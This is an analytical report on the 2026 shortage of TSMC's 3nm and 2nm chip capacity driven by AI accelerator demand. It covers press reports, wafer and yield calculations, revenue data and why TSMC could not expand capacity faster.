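# The 2026 shortage of TSMC's advanced chip capacity

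## What was reported in March 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. It is the largest such manufacturer and makes nearly all the leading processors for training and running AI models. Between 12 and 30 March 2026, analysts, chip designers and newspapers in Taiwan and South Korea reported a shortage at TSMC because AI orders had filled its most advanced production lines. They said TSMC was rationing its 3nm capacity and customers had booked all of its newer 2nm capacity through 2028. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, was reworking a product planned for 2028 because it could not get enough capacity on an even newer process. Korean newspapers expected customers to turn to Samsung, TSMC's much smaller rival.

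The shortage mattered to AI companies because it limited how much they could sell. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that in February alone Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added subscriptions and usage worth $6 billion a year, and argued that it would have added more with more computing power. They had also asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster of AI chips and found everything taken. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, by then almost two generations old. The claim that Anthropic would have added more is a guess, and the responses from cloud companies are anecdotal. The Hopper prices are better evidence, since old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. The hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) had steeply raised their spending plans. Financial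 analysts' forecasts of Google's 2026 spending on buildings and equipment had roughly doubled. Chiam and colleagues thought these companies would have spent still more if enough chips had been available.

### Foundries, wafers and process nodes

Nvidia, AMD and Apple design advanced chips but have no factories to make them, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Chosun Ilbo's *Samsung secures Tesla, NVIDIA orders as TSMC faces AI-driven demand surge* gives TSMC 72% of the world foundry market in the last quarter of 2025 and Samsung 7%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to have 44% of a much wider market, which IDC calls "Foundry 2.0", in 2026. Both figures cover more than leading AI chips, where TSMC has nearly all of the business.

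A foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Over several months, its machines build many copies of the same circuit on the wafer, and a saw then cuts it into separate chips, called dies. A speck of dust or a misprinted layer ruins some dies, and the share that work is called the yield.

A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and the main dies of an AI processor are close to that size. The same wafer has room for more than 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each. A flaw that ruins one die therefore wastes about a sixtieth of the wafer for an AI chip designer, but less than a six-hundredth for a phone maker. Nvidia's current and next generations, Blackwell and Rubin, each put two of these large dies in one package, so even a modest number of finished products uses many wafers. The industry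 therefore measures capacity in wafers, usually as wafer starts per month, which is the number of wafers a line can begin processing in a month. According to Zeng, TSMC had raised its 3nm target to 165,000 wafers a month by the end of March.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names like "3nm", but no part of a 3nm chip measures three nanometres. TSMC says N2P, an improved version of its 2nm process, has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E, a common version of its 3nm process. If the names were lengths, N2P would fit 2.25 times as many transistors into the same area (the square of 3/2).

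Three nodes recur in the March reports:

- N3, the 3nm family, uses FinFET transistors, in which the gate that switches the current covers three sides of an upright fin of silicon. TSMC dates its high-volume production to 2022. The first version had poor yields and cost too much, according to Chiam and colleagues, and most customers waited for the cheaper N3E. Until 2026 most N3 wafers went into phones and personal computers.
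- N2, the 2nm family, is TSMC's first with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin stacked sheets of silicon on every side and so controls the current better. It entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. Over N3E, TSMC advertises N2P as 18% faster at the same power, or as using 36% less power at the same speed.
- A16, which the press often calls 1.6nm, keeps the nanosheets and moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. On an ordinary chip, power and signal wires compete for space on the front, and voltage drops along the way. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* describes TSMC's method, which connects the rear wiring directly to each transistor, as the most complex and expensive way of doing this, and also the most efficient. TSMC was aiming for a gain of 8–10% in speed over N2P and a cut of 15–20% in power. It intended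 A16 for large computing chips and planned volume production for the second half of 2026.

A customer who fails to get N3 wafers cannot switch to N2 the next quarter, because the transistors differ and engineers have to redesign the chip. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in January that customers now need two to three years to prepare a product for an advanced process and another one to two years to reach full volume. Much of what the press described in March was therefore competition for production slots for products that would reach the market in 2027 or 2028.

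### What goes into an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Each accelerator combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. TSMC makes the logic dies for the leading products. HBM is ordinary working memory stacked in layers so that it can supply data to the logic dies fast enough, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three companies that make it. An advanced package joins the logic and memory on a common base. TSMC's main packaging method is called CoWoS.

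A shortage of one part delays the whole product and can change demand for the other parts. In March, Taiwan's Commercial Times, citing supply-chain sources, reported that Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin, was short of the newest memory, HBM4. According to Benzinga's *Nvidia Rubin GPU Faces Possible Delay As HBM4 Supply Falls Short*, this had led to cuts in the number of wafers planned for Rubin. If so, the memory shortage was slightly reducing demand for the 3nm lines, which others were describing as full. Packaging had been the tightest part of the chain in earlier years, but Chiam and colleagues judged that it was easing.

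AI chips other than the accelerators also need N3. Nvidia's Rubin racks contain a companion processor, Vera, and a new generation of switches to connect the GPUs, and both use 3nm wafers.

### The reports by date

The shortage had already been reported in January, and the March reports added numbers, a date and the name of a product. On 9 January, TechNode's *TSMC slows launch of new 3nm projects, encourages clients to consider 2nm* (2026) cited unnamed chipmakers who said that TSMC had temporarily stopped accepting new 3nm projects and was steering customers towards 2nm. At the end of that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a dinner for suppliers and said that TSMC would have to work as hard as it could all year. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, wrote in its account of the dinner that 2nm capacity was reportedly already full.

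On 12 March, Chiam, Xie and Wang, writing for SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and that TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for two years. These figures come from the firm's own model, which combines estimates of how many chips each company will ship with estimates of what TSMC's factories can produce. SemiAnalysis discloses this in its chart labels. But TSMC does not publish wafer counts by customer, so outsiders can test the result only against indirect evidence, such as TSMC's revenue by node.

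On Sunday 22 March, the Taiwanese financial site cnYES reported that Nvidia could not secure enough A16 capacity for Feynman, the generation after Rubin, and would make only the most critical parts on that process. Malik (2026), in *Nvidia Hits A Snag*, notes that cnYES attributed this to "industry reports". On Monday the Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese business newspaper, reported that the scarce process was 2nm and that Feynman "could require" a redesign, according to TradingPedia (2026). The two reports are compatible, since A16 derives from 2nm, but the Economic Daily News described a redesign only as a possibility, while cnYES described a plan. The Economic Daily News also claimed in the same article that customers had taken all of TSMC's 2nm capacity through 2028 and perhaps beyond, and this claim spread much more widely.

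On 24 March, Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing at Broadcom, the chip designer that works with Google on its TPUs, told reporters in Taipei that TSMC's capacity was reaching its limits. *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would have called that capacity "infinite" until a few years earlier, but that it had "choked the supply chain in 2026". He also said that he was not overly worried, because new capacity would ease matters in time. TSMC did not immediately reply to Reuters, which carried the story. Ramachandran markets networking components and probably does not negotiate Broadcom's wafer supply, and he named no node. Even so, this is the firmest statement by a customer from that month. It supports the general claim of a shortage but adds no evidence about the specific claims on 2nm and Feynman.

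DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, published the report about "loyal" customers around 27 March. *TSMC prioritises AI, core clients; 3nm capacity remains constrained* cited chip design companies, unnamed in its summary, as judging 3nm to be the tightest part of the advanced supply. The phrase about loyalty reached English readers through Zuhair's *TSMC's 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained*, which said that only long-term, "loyal" customers were getting their chips. Zuhair named Apple and Nvidia as the likely winners, which was his own inference. TechNode, citing a Chinese website's account of the DIGITIMES article, reported that some companies had grown reluctant to accept orders from their own customers because they could not be sure of getting the wafers.

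Design companies know first-hand what TSMC has offered them but much less about what it has offered their competitors, so a company that received too little has some reason to blame favouritism. Wei rejected that idea three weeks later on TSMC's April earnings call, where he said that the company would not prioritise specific customers, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC expands global 3nm capacity to meet rising AI demand* (2026).

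In the last days of March, the claim about 2028 spread through the Korean press and from there into English-language outlets. Asia Business Daily's *Even Nvidia Can't Secure Supply* reported it on 28 March and added that customers had already reserved all of TSMC's fourth factory in Arizona, though construction had not begun. Chosun Ilbo, one of South Korea's largest newspapers, published a similar report around 30 March. By that evening, SamMobile (2026), a site about Samsung products, had also covered the claim. PC Gamer's version was titled *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028*.

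Most of this coverage traces back to one Taiwanese newspaper, the Economic Daily News, so the number of outlets adds very little confirmation. Asia Business Daily quoted the newspaper directly. Chosun Ilbo cited "Taiwan's Economic Daily and other sources", and PC Gamer cited Chosun Ilbo. (The English text of the Chosun article dates its Taiwanese source to "the 20th", three days before the Monday article, so there may have been an earlier article, or the date may be a mistake.) The Korea Herald, as relayed by Benzinga, cited only "industry reports".

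The claim also changed from one outlet to the next. The Economic Daily News had written about 2nm capacity, but Asia Business Daily and PC Gamer reported that TSMC as a whole was booked until 2028. Chosun Ilbo described the Arizona factory as fully reserved, while Benzinga's summary of the Korea Herald said it was only "nearing full allocation". The first English accounts of the Taiwanese article named Nvidia and Meta as customers, and Chosun Ilbo later named Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple. The claim could still be true despite these differences, because a foundry that plans years ahead with its customers could well have commitments for most of a new node's early output, though it is unclear what "sold out" would mean in that case.

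### What TSMC had said in January

TSMC had already made its own position public on 15 January, in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Laura Chen, an analyst at Citigroup, asked whether the company considered the electricity supply for data centres when planning new factories. Many people in the industry then regarded electricity as the real limit on AI. Wei replied that he had asked the cloud companies, his customers' customers, the same question. They told him that they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should solve that problem before turning to the others. Wei said he had also looked into turbines, nuclear plants, server racks and cooling, and found everything "so far, so good".

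Wei was repeating what cloud companies had told him, and buyers who want more wafers have good reason to tell their supplier that wafers are the problem. But Wei accepted their explanation. He called capacity "very tight" and said that TSMC would have to work extremely hard "this year, next year" to narrow the gap between supply and demand. TSMC planned capital expenditure (spending on factories and equipment) of $52–56 billion in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said that he had spent three or four months questioning customers and cloud companies before committing the money. He had commercial reasons to talk up demand, but raising the budget by about a third suggests that he believed it was real.

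The January call supports some of the March reports much better than others. Wei said that TSMC was converting some of its older 5nm capacity to 3nm wherever necessary, which fits with SemiAnalysis's picture of an overloaded N3. On 2nm, he described strong demand from both phone and AI customers and a faster increase in output during 2026. This falls well short of saying that 2nm was fully booked through 2028, and the period of tight supply he described ran only to the end of 2027. TSMC later extended its own timeline. Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that the company would build one more 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, beyond those already planned, with production due to start in the first half of 2028.

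## How AI chips filled the 3nm production lines

While chips for phones and personal computers were filling TSMC's 3nm lines, most AI accelerators stayed on the 5nm family, which includes the processes TSMC sells as 4nm. Nearly every large accelerator designer then moved to 3nm within about a year, while phone and computer makers still needed the same lines. TrendForce (2026) wrote at the end of April that AI chips were moving quickly from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, and that high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to newer processes in large numbers.

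Nvidia moved to 3nm for Rubin because Blackwell's two main dies had no room to grow, so it could add transistors only by using more dies or a denser process. Rubin still has two full-sized dies, but Nvidia put some of the input and output circuits on small separate dies (chiplets). According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), the chip has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than Blackwell.

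### The chips that use N3

Chiam and colleagues listed the AI chips that had moved to N3 or were about to:

| Designer | Chips on N3 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin GPU, Vera CPU, NVLink 6 switch, Spectrum-6 switch | Rubin production grows during 2026; Blackwell uses a 4nm process |
| Google, with Broadcom | TPU v7 and v8 | v7 in production during 2025; v8 begins in 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers in early 2026, large output in the second half |
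| AMD | MI350X and some supporting dies of MI400 | MI350X was already on N3; the compute dies of MI400 use N2 |
| Meta | MTIA | Much smaller volumes |
| Broadcom | Tomahawk 6 switch | One of several new network switches on N3 |

Google's TPU reached N3 before Nvidia's and Amazon's chips, and TPU orders for 2026 grew sharply because both Google and outside customers such as Anthropic wanted more. Amazon's demand was still rising in the autumn. Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026) said that Amazon had been sending TSMC more AI chip designs, and that its chip unit, Annapurna, had received more 3nm capacity as a result.

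Rubin adds more to demand for 3nm wafers than any other product on the list, even though Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. Continued Blackwell sales made the shortage worse, because TSMC could have converted the Blackwell lines to 3nm if Nvidia had switched completely to Rubin.

Rubin's companion chips also need many wafers. The standard rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink switch chips. Vera's main die is also made on 3nm at the largest printable size. Chu and colleagues note that Nvidia doubled the number of switch chips per rack from the previous generation. Other switches, such as Spectrum-6, connect the racks. The optical links between them need signal-processing chips, which also begin moving to 3nm with Rubin.

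Wei described two more sources of demand. In April, in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he listed HBM base dies, the bottom layer in each stack of memory, among the uses of 3nm. In July, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, were making CPUs prominent again in AI data centres. Demand for those CPUs added to the demand for accelerators, and almost all of their designers were TSMC customers, whichever type of CPU they made.

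### From 60% to 86% of output

In the March model, AI chips take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include accelerators, the CPUs that work alongside them and networking chips. Chiam and colleagues gave two reasons for the jump. The first was that phone makers already planned to move many products to N2, and the N3 shortage was pushing them to do it sooner. The second was that products staying on N3 would probably not get all the wafers they needed.

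The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* gave the 86% as the share of "AI accelerators". This overstates the accelerators' share, since the figure also includes the CPUs and the networking chips. But Chiam and colleagues don't mention HBM base dies in the three groups they name. If they left those wafers out of the AI total, AI's true share would be somewhat higher than their figure.

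The 2027 estimate is hard to reconcile with another from the same firm. In an article about Apple and TSMC, SemiAnalysis projected that Nvidia would use more N3 wafers than Apple "by 4Q27". But if AI takes 86% of N3 in 2027, Apple and every other maker of phones and PCs must share the remaining 14%. If Nvidia overtook Apple only at the end of the year, its share would be below 14% for most of 2027, and Google, Amazon, AMD and other AI chip designers would be using more than 70% of all N3 wafers. That is implausible when Rubin is the largest source of new demand. Perhaps "by" allows for a much earlier date, or the firm revised its model between the two articles. In September, Chen's sources still named Nvidia and Apple as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced capacity.

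#### The shares in wafers

Because total capacity is growing, the shares need to be combined with capacity figures to show how much the phone and computer makers stand to lose. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, cited a September report in Taiwan's United Daily News that TSMC had shared its expansion plans with suppliers. The report put N3 capacity at 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 in mid-2027. 김 (2026), in *TSMC, 올해 4분기 3나노 생산량 18만장 예상…엔비디아 등 주문 수요 영향*, a Korean newspaper report from August, also gave 180,000 for the last quarter of 2026.

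Suppose that capacity rises evenly between those dates, starting from 125,000, and then stays at 210,000 for the second half of 2027. The average is then 152,500 wafers a month in 2026 and 202,500 in 2027. Rounding the first AI share up to 60% gives:

| Wafers a month (yearly average) | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All N3 capacity | 152,500 | 202,500 | +33% |
| AI chips (60%, then 86%) | 91,500 | 174,000 | +90% |
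| Everything else | 61,000 | 28,000 | −54% |

N3 wafers for AI chips nearly double, a gain of about 83,000 a month, while all other N3 wafers fall by a little more than half. New capacity, which adds a third to TSMC's N3 total, supplies 50,000 of the additional AI wafers. The other 33,000, or two-fifths of the gain, would have to come from the supply for phones, computers and other products.

This table combines shares from a model published in March with capacity figures from a press report six months later, and neither source is TSMC. If TSMC expanded faster than Chiam and colleagues had assumed, the additional wafers might not be divided in the same proportions. It is also uncertain how capacity grew within 2026. TechNode, citing supply-chain sources, put it at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, well above what a steady increase would give. Using the middle of that range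 raises the 2026 average to about 163,000, in which case AI wafers grow by 78% in 2027 and non-AI wafers fall by 57%. The overall pattern stays the same, mainly because no plausible amount of new capacity makes up for the drop in the non-AI share from 40% to 14%.

### How many chips come from one wafer

Wafers have to be turned into chips before anyone can say what the shortage cost in GPUs. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

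$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where $d$ is the diameter of the wafer and $S$ is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second term corrects for the edge, where the round wafer cuts through square dies. It takes the circumference and removes one die for every length equal to a die's diagonal.

HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of Rubin's two compute dies at around 800 mm². With $d$ = 300 mm and $S$ = 800 mm², the first term is 88.4. The diagonal is $\sqrt{1600}$ = 40 mm, so the second term is 942.5 / 40 = 23.6. The difference is 64.8, so the wafer holds 64 whole dies and loses more than a quarter of its area at the edge. For a 100 mm² phone processor, the same formula gives 640 dies, with less than a tenth of the wafer lost at the edge.

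Some of the 64 will not work. The simplest yield model assumes that flaws land on the wafer at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, and that a single flaw ruins a die. The chance that a die of area $A$ has none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

A Rubin die has an area of 8 cm², and a phone processor has an area of 1 cm². TSMC does not publish the flaw rate of N3, so the rates below are only illustrations:

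| Flaws per cm² | Yield, 800 mm² die | Working dies per wafer | Yield, 100 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 43 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 45% | 29 | 90% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 13 | 82% |

When the flaw rate doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, a phone maker loses less than a tenth of its working chips, but the designer of the large die loses more than half. This is why designers of large accelerators benefit so much from waiting until a process is mature.

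The model underestimates how many dies can be sold in practice. Flaws tend to cluster, which leaves more dies clean, and designers of large chips build in spare parts. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia prints 91 processor cores on each Vera die and sells the chip with 88. A Vera die with up to three flawed cores can therefore still be sold as a complete product.

### Turning phone wafers into GPUs

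If phone makers needed fewer wafers, AI designers could have them. Chiam and colleagues expected this to happen to some degree, because memory had become expensive and was pushing up the price of phones. They put smartphone wafer starts on N3 at 437,000 for 2026 and worked out what some of those wafers would make instead:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPU v7s |
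|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

They called the 25% case extreme. If a phone processor measures 100 mm² and 90% of those made work, 109,000 wafers would yield about 63 million working processors, so each extra Rubin GPU would replace about 90 of them.

The GPU figure is strangely low. Dividing 0.7 million GPUs by 109,250 wafers gives 6.4 GPUs per wafer. The formula gives 64 dies per wafer, and each GPU needs two, so a wafer with no defects would make 32 GPUs, five times as many. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because any figure between 0.65 and 0.75 million gives six or seven GPUs per wafer.

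Part of the gap could come from the other 3nm chips in the rack, if the estimate includes them. The rack has 36 Vera CPUs and 36 switches for its 72 GPUs, or half a Vera and half a switch per GPU. Vera's main die is full-sized. Chu and colleagues give no size for the switch, which is a single die. If it is just as large, each GPU needs three large dies in total, and a flawless wafer provides enough for 21 GPUs. With 0.10 flaws per square centimetre, the number falls to between nine and ten.

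The documented causes explain a large part of the difference, but the rest remains unexplained. A figure as low as 6.4 would mean that only about 30% of the large dies worked, or 20% if the estimate covers only the GPU's own two dies. Either yield would be poor for a process in its fourth year, particularly for designs with spare parts. The smaller dies around Vera, which are also on 3nm, and the optical signal chips would use some more of the wafer. Nvidia also loses some GPUs in packaging, after their dies have passed testing. But the public part of the article by Chiam and colleagues gives no yield and does not say whether "Rubin GPU" means the GPU alone or the GPU with its share of the rack.

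The TPU figure comes to about 14 per wafer, so Chiam and colleagues must be assuming that a TPU v7 uses less than half as much of a wafer as a Rubin GPU. They don't publish a breakdown for this figure either.

If a wafer really makes 15 Rubin GPUs, a quarter of the phone wafers would make about 1.6 million of them, and weak phone sales would help AI companies far more than the article suggests. This assumes that Nvidia could also get the memory and packaging for them, and Chiam and colleagues warned that wafers alone would not be enough.

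### TSMC's revenue as a check on the model

Every quarter TSMC breaks down its revenue by node and by use. AI chips fall under high-performance computing (HPC), which also includes processors for ordinary servers and personal computers. The first two columns below come from TSMC's earnings calls, and the third comes from a Chinese transcript of the October call in 张's *台积电法说会*. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports the same shares by node.

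| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| 2nm, share of wafer revenue | not listed | 3% | 8% |
| 3nm | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5nm | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7nm | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| HPC, share of all revenue | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 26% | 22% | 21% |

These shares move in the direction the model predicts. Phone orders are seasonal, so it is safer to compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier than with the one just before it. For the third quarter of 2025, TSMC (2025) reported shares of 23% for 3nm, 37% for 5nm and 57% for HPC. Over the following year, the 3nm share rose by ten percentage points and the HPC share by eleven. The shift towards HPC began before the shortage, though. According to SemiAnalysis, HPC rose from 36% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 to 58% in 2025, while smartphones fell from 46%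 to 29%.

Revenue from 3nm roughly doubled in dollars between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, assuming wafers made up the same part of total revenue in both years. Revenue from 5nm also grew, by around 7%, even though its share dropped by nine points. That fits with Nvidia still buying 4nm wafers for Blackwell. Smartphone revenue was about 5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first, so phone makers had not yet cut their total spending at TSMC, and smartphones' falling share mostly reflects how quickly HPC grew.

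None of this can confirm that AI took 60% of N3 wafers. TSMC does not say how much of its 3nm revenue comes from HPC. In the first quarter, 3nm brought in 25% of wafer revenue, while everything other than HPC brought in 39% of total revenue, so based on those figures alone, every 3nm wafer could have gone into a phone, a car or a household device. Wei gave better evidence in April, when Bank of America analyst Haas Liu asked which applications were behind the strong demand for 3nm. Wei answered, "It's still the HPC AI applications," but gave no percentage.

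Revenue shares also differ from wafer shares because prices differ. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, 3nm revenue grew by about 70%, while reported capacity grew by only 38–50% over the full year. Higher prices and better use of existing lines may explain some of the difference. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of the year. Wafers also take months to finish, so revenue in one quarter reflects production that began in an earlier one. The capacity figures, which come from unnamed suppliers, could also be too low.

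Phone makers may have been shifting their spending to 2nm (N2), as Chiam and colleagues had predicted in March. From the second quarter to the third, TSMC's 2nm revenue rose by about $2.5 billion, while its smartphone revenue from all nodes rose by less than $1 billion. TSMC does not say who bought the 2nm wafers, but if phone makers bought most of them, they must have spent less on 3nm and older processes than in the previous quarter.

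## Why TSMC could not quickly add capacity

TSMC had enough money to expand but lacked finished factory space. At the end of March 2026 it held $106 billion in cash and securities, more than its capital expenditure over the previous three years. Wei told investors in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. On that schedule, a factory that TSMC decided to build in March 2026 would start production in 2028 or early 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

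### From the decision to the first wafers

TSMC needs land and permits before it can start construction. In Taiwan, it gives its newest process priority on its land because the engineers who start up a new process need to work closely with the researchers who developed it. New 3nm lines therefore had to compete with 2nm lines for sites. In Arizona, TSMC had started building its third factory by January 2026 but was still applying for permits for the fourth.

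The core of the building is the cleanroom, a hall where filtered air keeps dust away from the wafers. Chiam and colleagues considered cleanroom space the main limit on 3nm capacity, since TSMC had to build more before installing more machines. Wei's answers in April fit that view. When an analyst suggested that cleanroom space was holding TSMC back, he said the company was trying to speed up both cleanroom construction and equipment purchases.

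TSMC orders the machines well in advance so they arrive when the cleanroom is ready. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the wafer, so TSMC has no other supplier if ASML's output falls short.

Equipment may also have held TSMC back, but the evidence is less clear. In April an analyst asked whether EUV supply was a problem, and Wei said only that he was very happy with his suppliers' support. In July TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that he did not foresee any bottlenecks to the expansion plans, though Wei mentioned a shortage of chip testers and rising tool prices. By October, according to 张's transcript, Huang described equipment supply as tight. TSMC's spending is weak evidence of the same problem. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would need to spend at least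 $19.4 billion in the last quarter, well above any earlier quarter of the year, to reach the bottom of its $60–64 billion budget. Late deliveries could explain the lower spending earlier in the year, but so could the ordinary timing of payments.

Once a factory building is finished, installing the machines and getting them to work together can take more than a year. TSMC had finished the building of its second Arizona factory by mid-January 2026, but it was still installing equipment in October and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That is a gap of at least a year and a half, even though TSMC had already brought the site's schedule forward. Part of this time is for qualification, when engineers run test wafers and adjust the process until the yield is good enough, and customers check that chips from the new factory match those from the old one.

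The new 3nm factory in Tainan appears to break Wei's rule, because production is due to start only about a year after TSMC announced it. Much of the construction was probably already under way before the announcement.

Even a working line does not produce chips to sell straight away, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September, which gives a rough idea of how long those steps take. The real time could be longer, because much of a foundry's inventory is unfinished wafers, and a wafer halfway through production is counted at only about half its final cost. But the figure also includes raw materials, finished chips and wafers made with older processes. Three months or more seems plausible for a 3nm wafer.

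### Getting more wafers from existing factories

Wei said in January that TSMC's upcoming spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. He expected most of the improvement before 2028 to come from higher productivity in existing factories.

A line's rated capacity normally allows for maintenance, repairs and test runs, so a factory that spends less time on these can run at more than 100% of capacity, as Chiam and colleagues expected of 3nm. Any single improvement adds little, however. Wei said that using AI in TSMC's own factories had raised productivity by 1% or 2%. On 165,000 wafers a month, 2% is 3,300 wafers, a small fraction of the additional 83,000 or so that AI chips would need in 2027.

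TSMC was also sending some 3nm wafers to other factories for part of their processing. Older machines can print the wider wires in a chip's upper layers. However, the slowest group of machines limits how many wafers a line can finish. If the EUV machines are the slowest, moving the upper layers elsewhere frees floor space but does not directly increase output.

Converting 5nm machines to 3nm adds more 3nm capacity, but it takes wafers away from other customers, such as Nvidia, which still needed the 5nm family for Blackwell. *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) argued that conversion was still a sound strategy, because 3nm earns higher margins and a customer would find it easier to move a 5nm design to TSMC's 3nm process than to Samsung's 4nm. This may well explain why TSMC was not worried about losing 5nm customers, but moving them to 3nm does not ease the shortage, because each one adds to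 the demand for 3nm wafers.

TSMC also planned to close two old factories, which work on smaller wafers, and use the space to support its advanced processes.

Together, these measures may have achieved more than Chiam and colleagues expected. By the United Daily News figures, 3nm capacity would grow by 38–50% during 2026, before the first new 3nm factory opens. If the figures are right, nearly all of this growth must have come from conversion, higher productivity and machines that TSMC fitted into existing buildings. Consistent with this, TSMC's 5nm revenue stayed at roughly $13 billion a quarter through the first three quarters of 2026, while its 3nm revenue rose steeply. But TSMC can convert a 5nm line or fill a spare space only once, so these gains will be hard to repeat.

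### The old limit on each node

TSMC had also limited its 3nm capacity on purpose. Wei said in April that the company had historically set a target capacity for each node and stopped adding more once it reached that target, but that it was departing from this practice for 3nm.

The practice made sense when phone makers were the main customers for advanced chips. They moved to each new node soon after it appeared, so a line that TSMC added late in a node's life might lose its customers before it had paid for itself. TSMC writes off its equipment over about five years. After that, Huang said, gross margins on a node are generally very high. By stopping expansion early, a company could therefore expect several years of very profitable production on old machines without the risk of buying new ones that nobody needed.

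In January 2026, UBS analyst Sunny Lin pointed out that a new node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production, but now stayed very high in the fourth or even the fifth. Wei replied that a second and third wave of customers kept arriving after the first. Most AI accelerators, for example, reached 3nm about four years after production began. TSMC has not published its original target for 3nm, but its decision to build three more factories implies that the target was too low.

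### The argument over underinvestment

Whether TSMC should have foreseen the shortage is disputed. Chiam and colleagues wrote that it had caught the company "flat-footed". They pointed out that the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

The figures that Huang gave in January make it possible to check this. He gave totals of $167 billion for 2021 to 2025 and $101 billion for the last three of those years, and subtraction gives the rest:

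| | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $66 billion together, or $33 billion a year | |
| 2023 | about $30 billion | |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 34% |
| 2026, January plan | $52–56 billion | |
| 2026, plan since July | $60–64 billion | 34–36% |

The last share uses TSMC's forecast of 44% sales growth in 2026. The company raised its forecast to that figure in October but left its spending plans unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

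Chiam and colleagues are right about the spending. In the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, TSMC spent about a tenth less per year than in the two years before. The money also bought less capacity, because tools were becoming more expensive. Huang said that 2nm capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3nm capacity. Still, TSMC mostly carried out the plan it had made before the AI boom, though it did not add to it. In 2021 it had announced that it would spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $96 billion.

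TSMC consistently reinvested about a third of its sales, but that does not establish that it was building enough capacity, because sales reflect what customers can buy today and factories have to meet demand several years later.

If TSMC had decided at the start of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, to build an extra 3nm factory, production would have begun in 2025 or at the start of 2026 and reached full output between 2026 and 2028. A decision in early 2024 would have added very little capacity by March 2026. To be better prepared, TSMC would therefore have had to commit the money during 2023, when most AI accelerators used the 5nm family and packaging was a tighter limit than wafers. Demand from other customers was also weak, and Wei said that markets outside AI only bottomed out in 2025.

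But TSMC had some warning of the need for 3nm. Wei said in July that customers prepare their products with TSMC so far in advance that the company has "a very good idea" of their plans for several years ahead. It therefore probably knew by 2024 that the main accelerators were moving to 3nm, but it could not know how much demand there would be for them.

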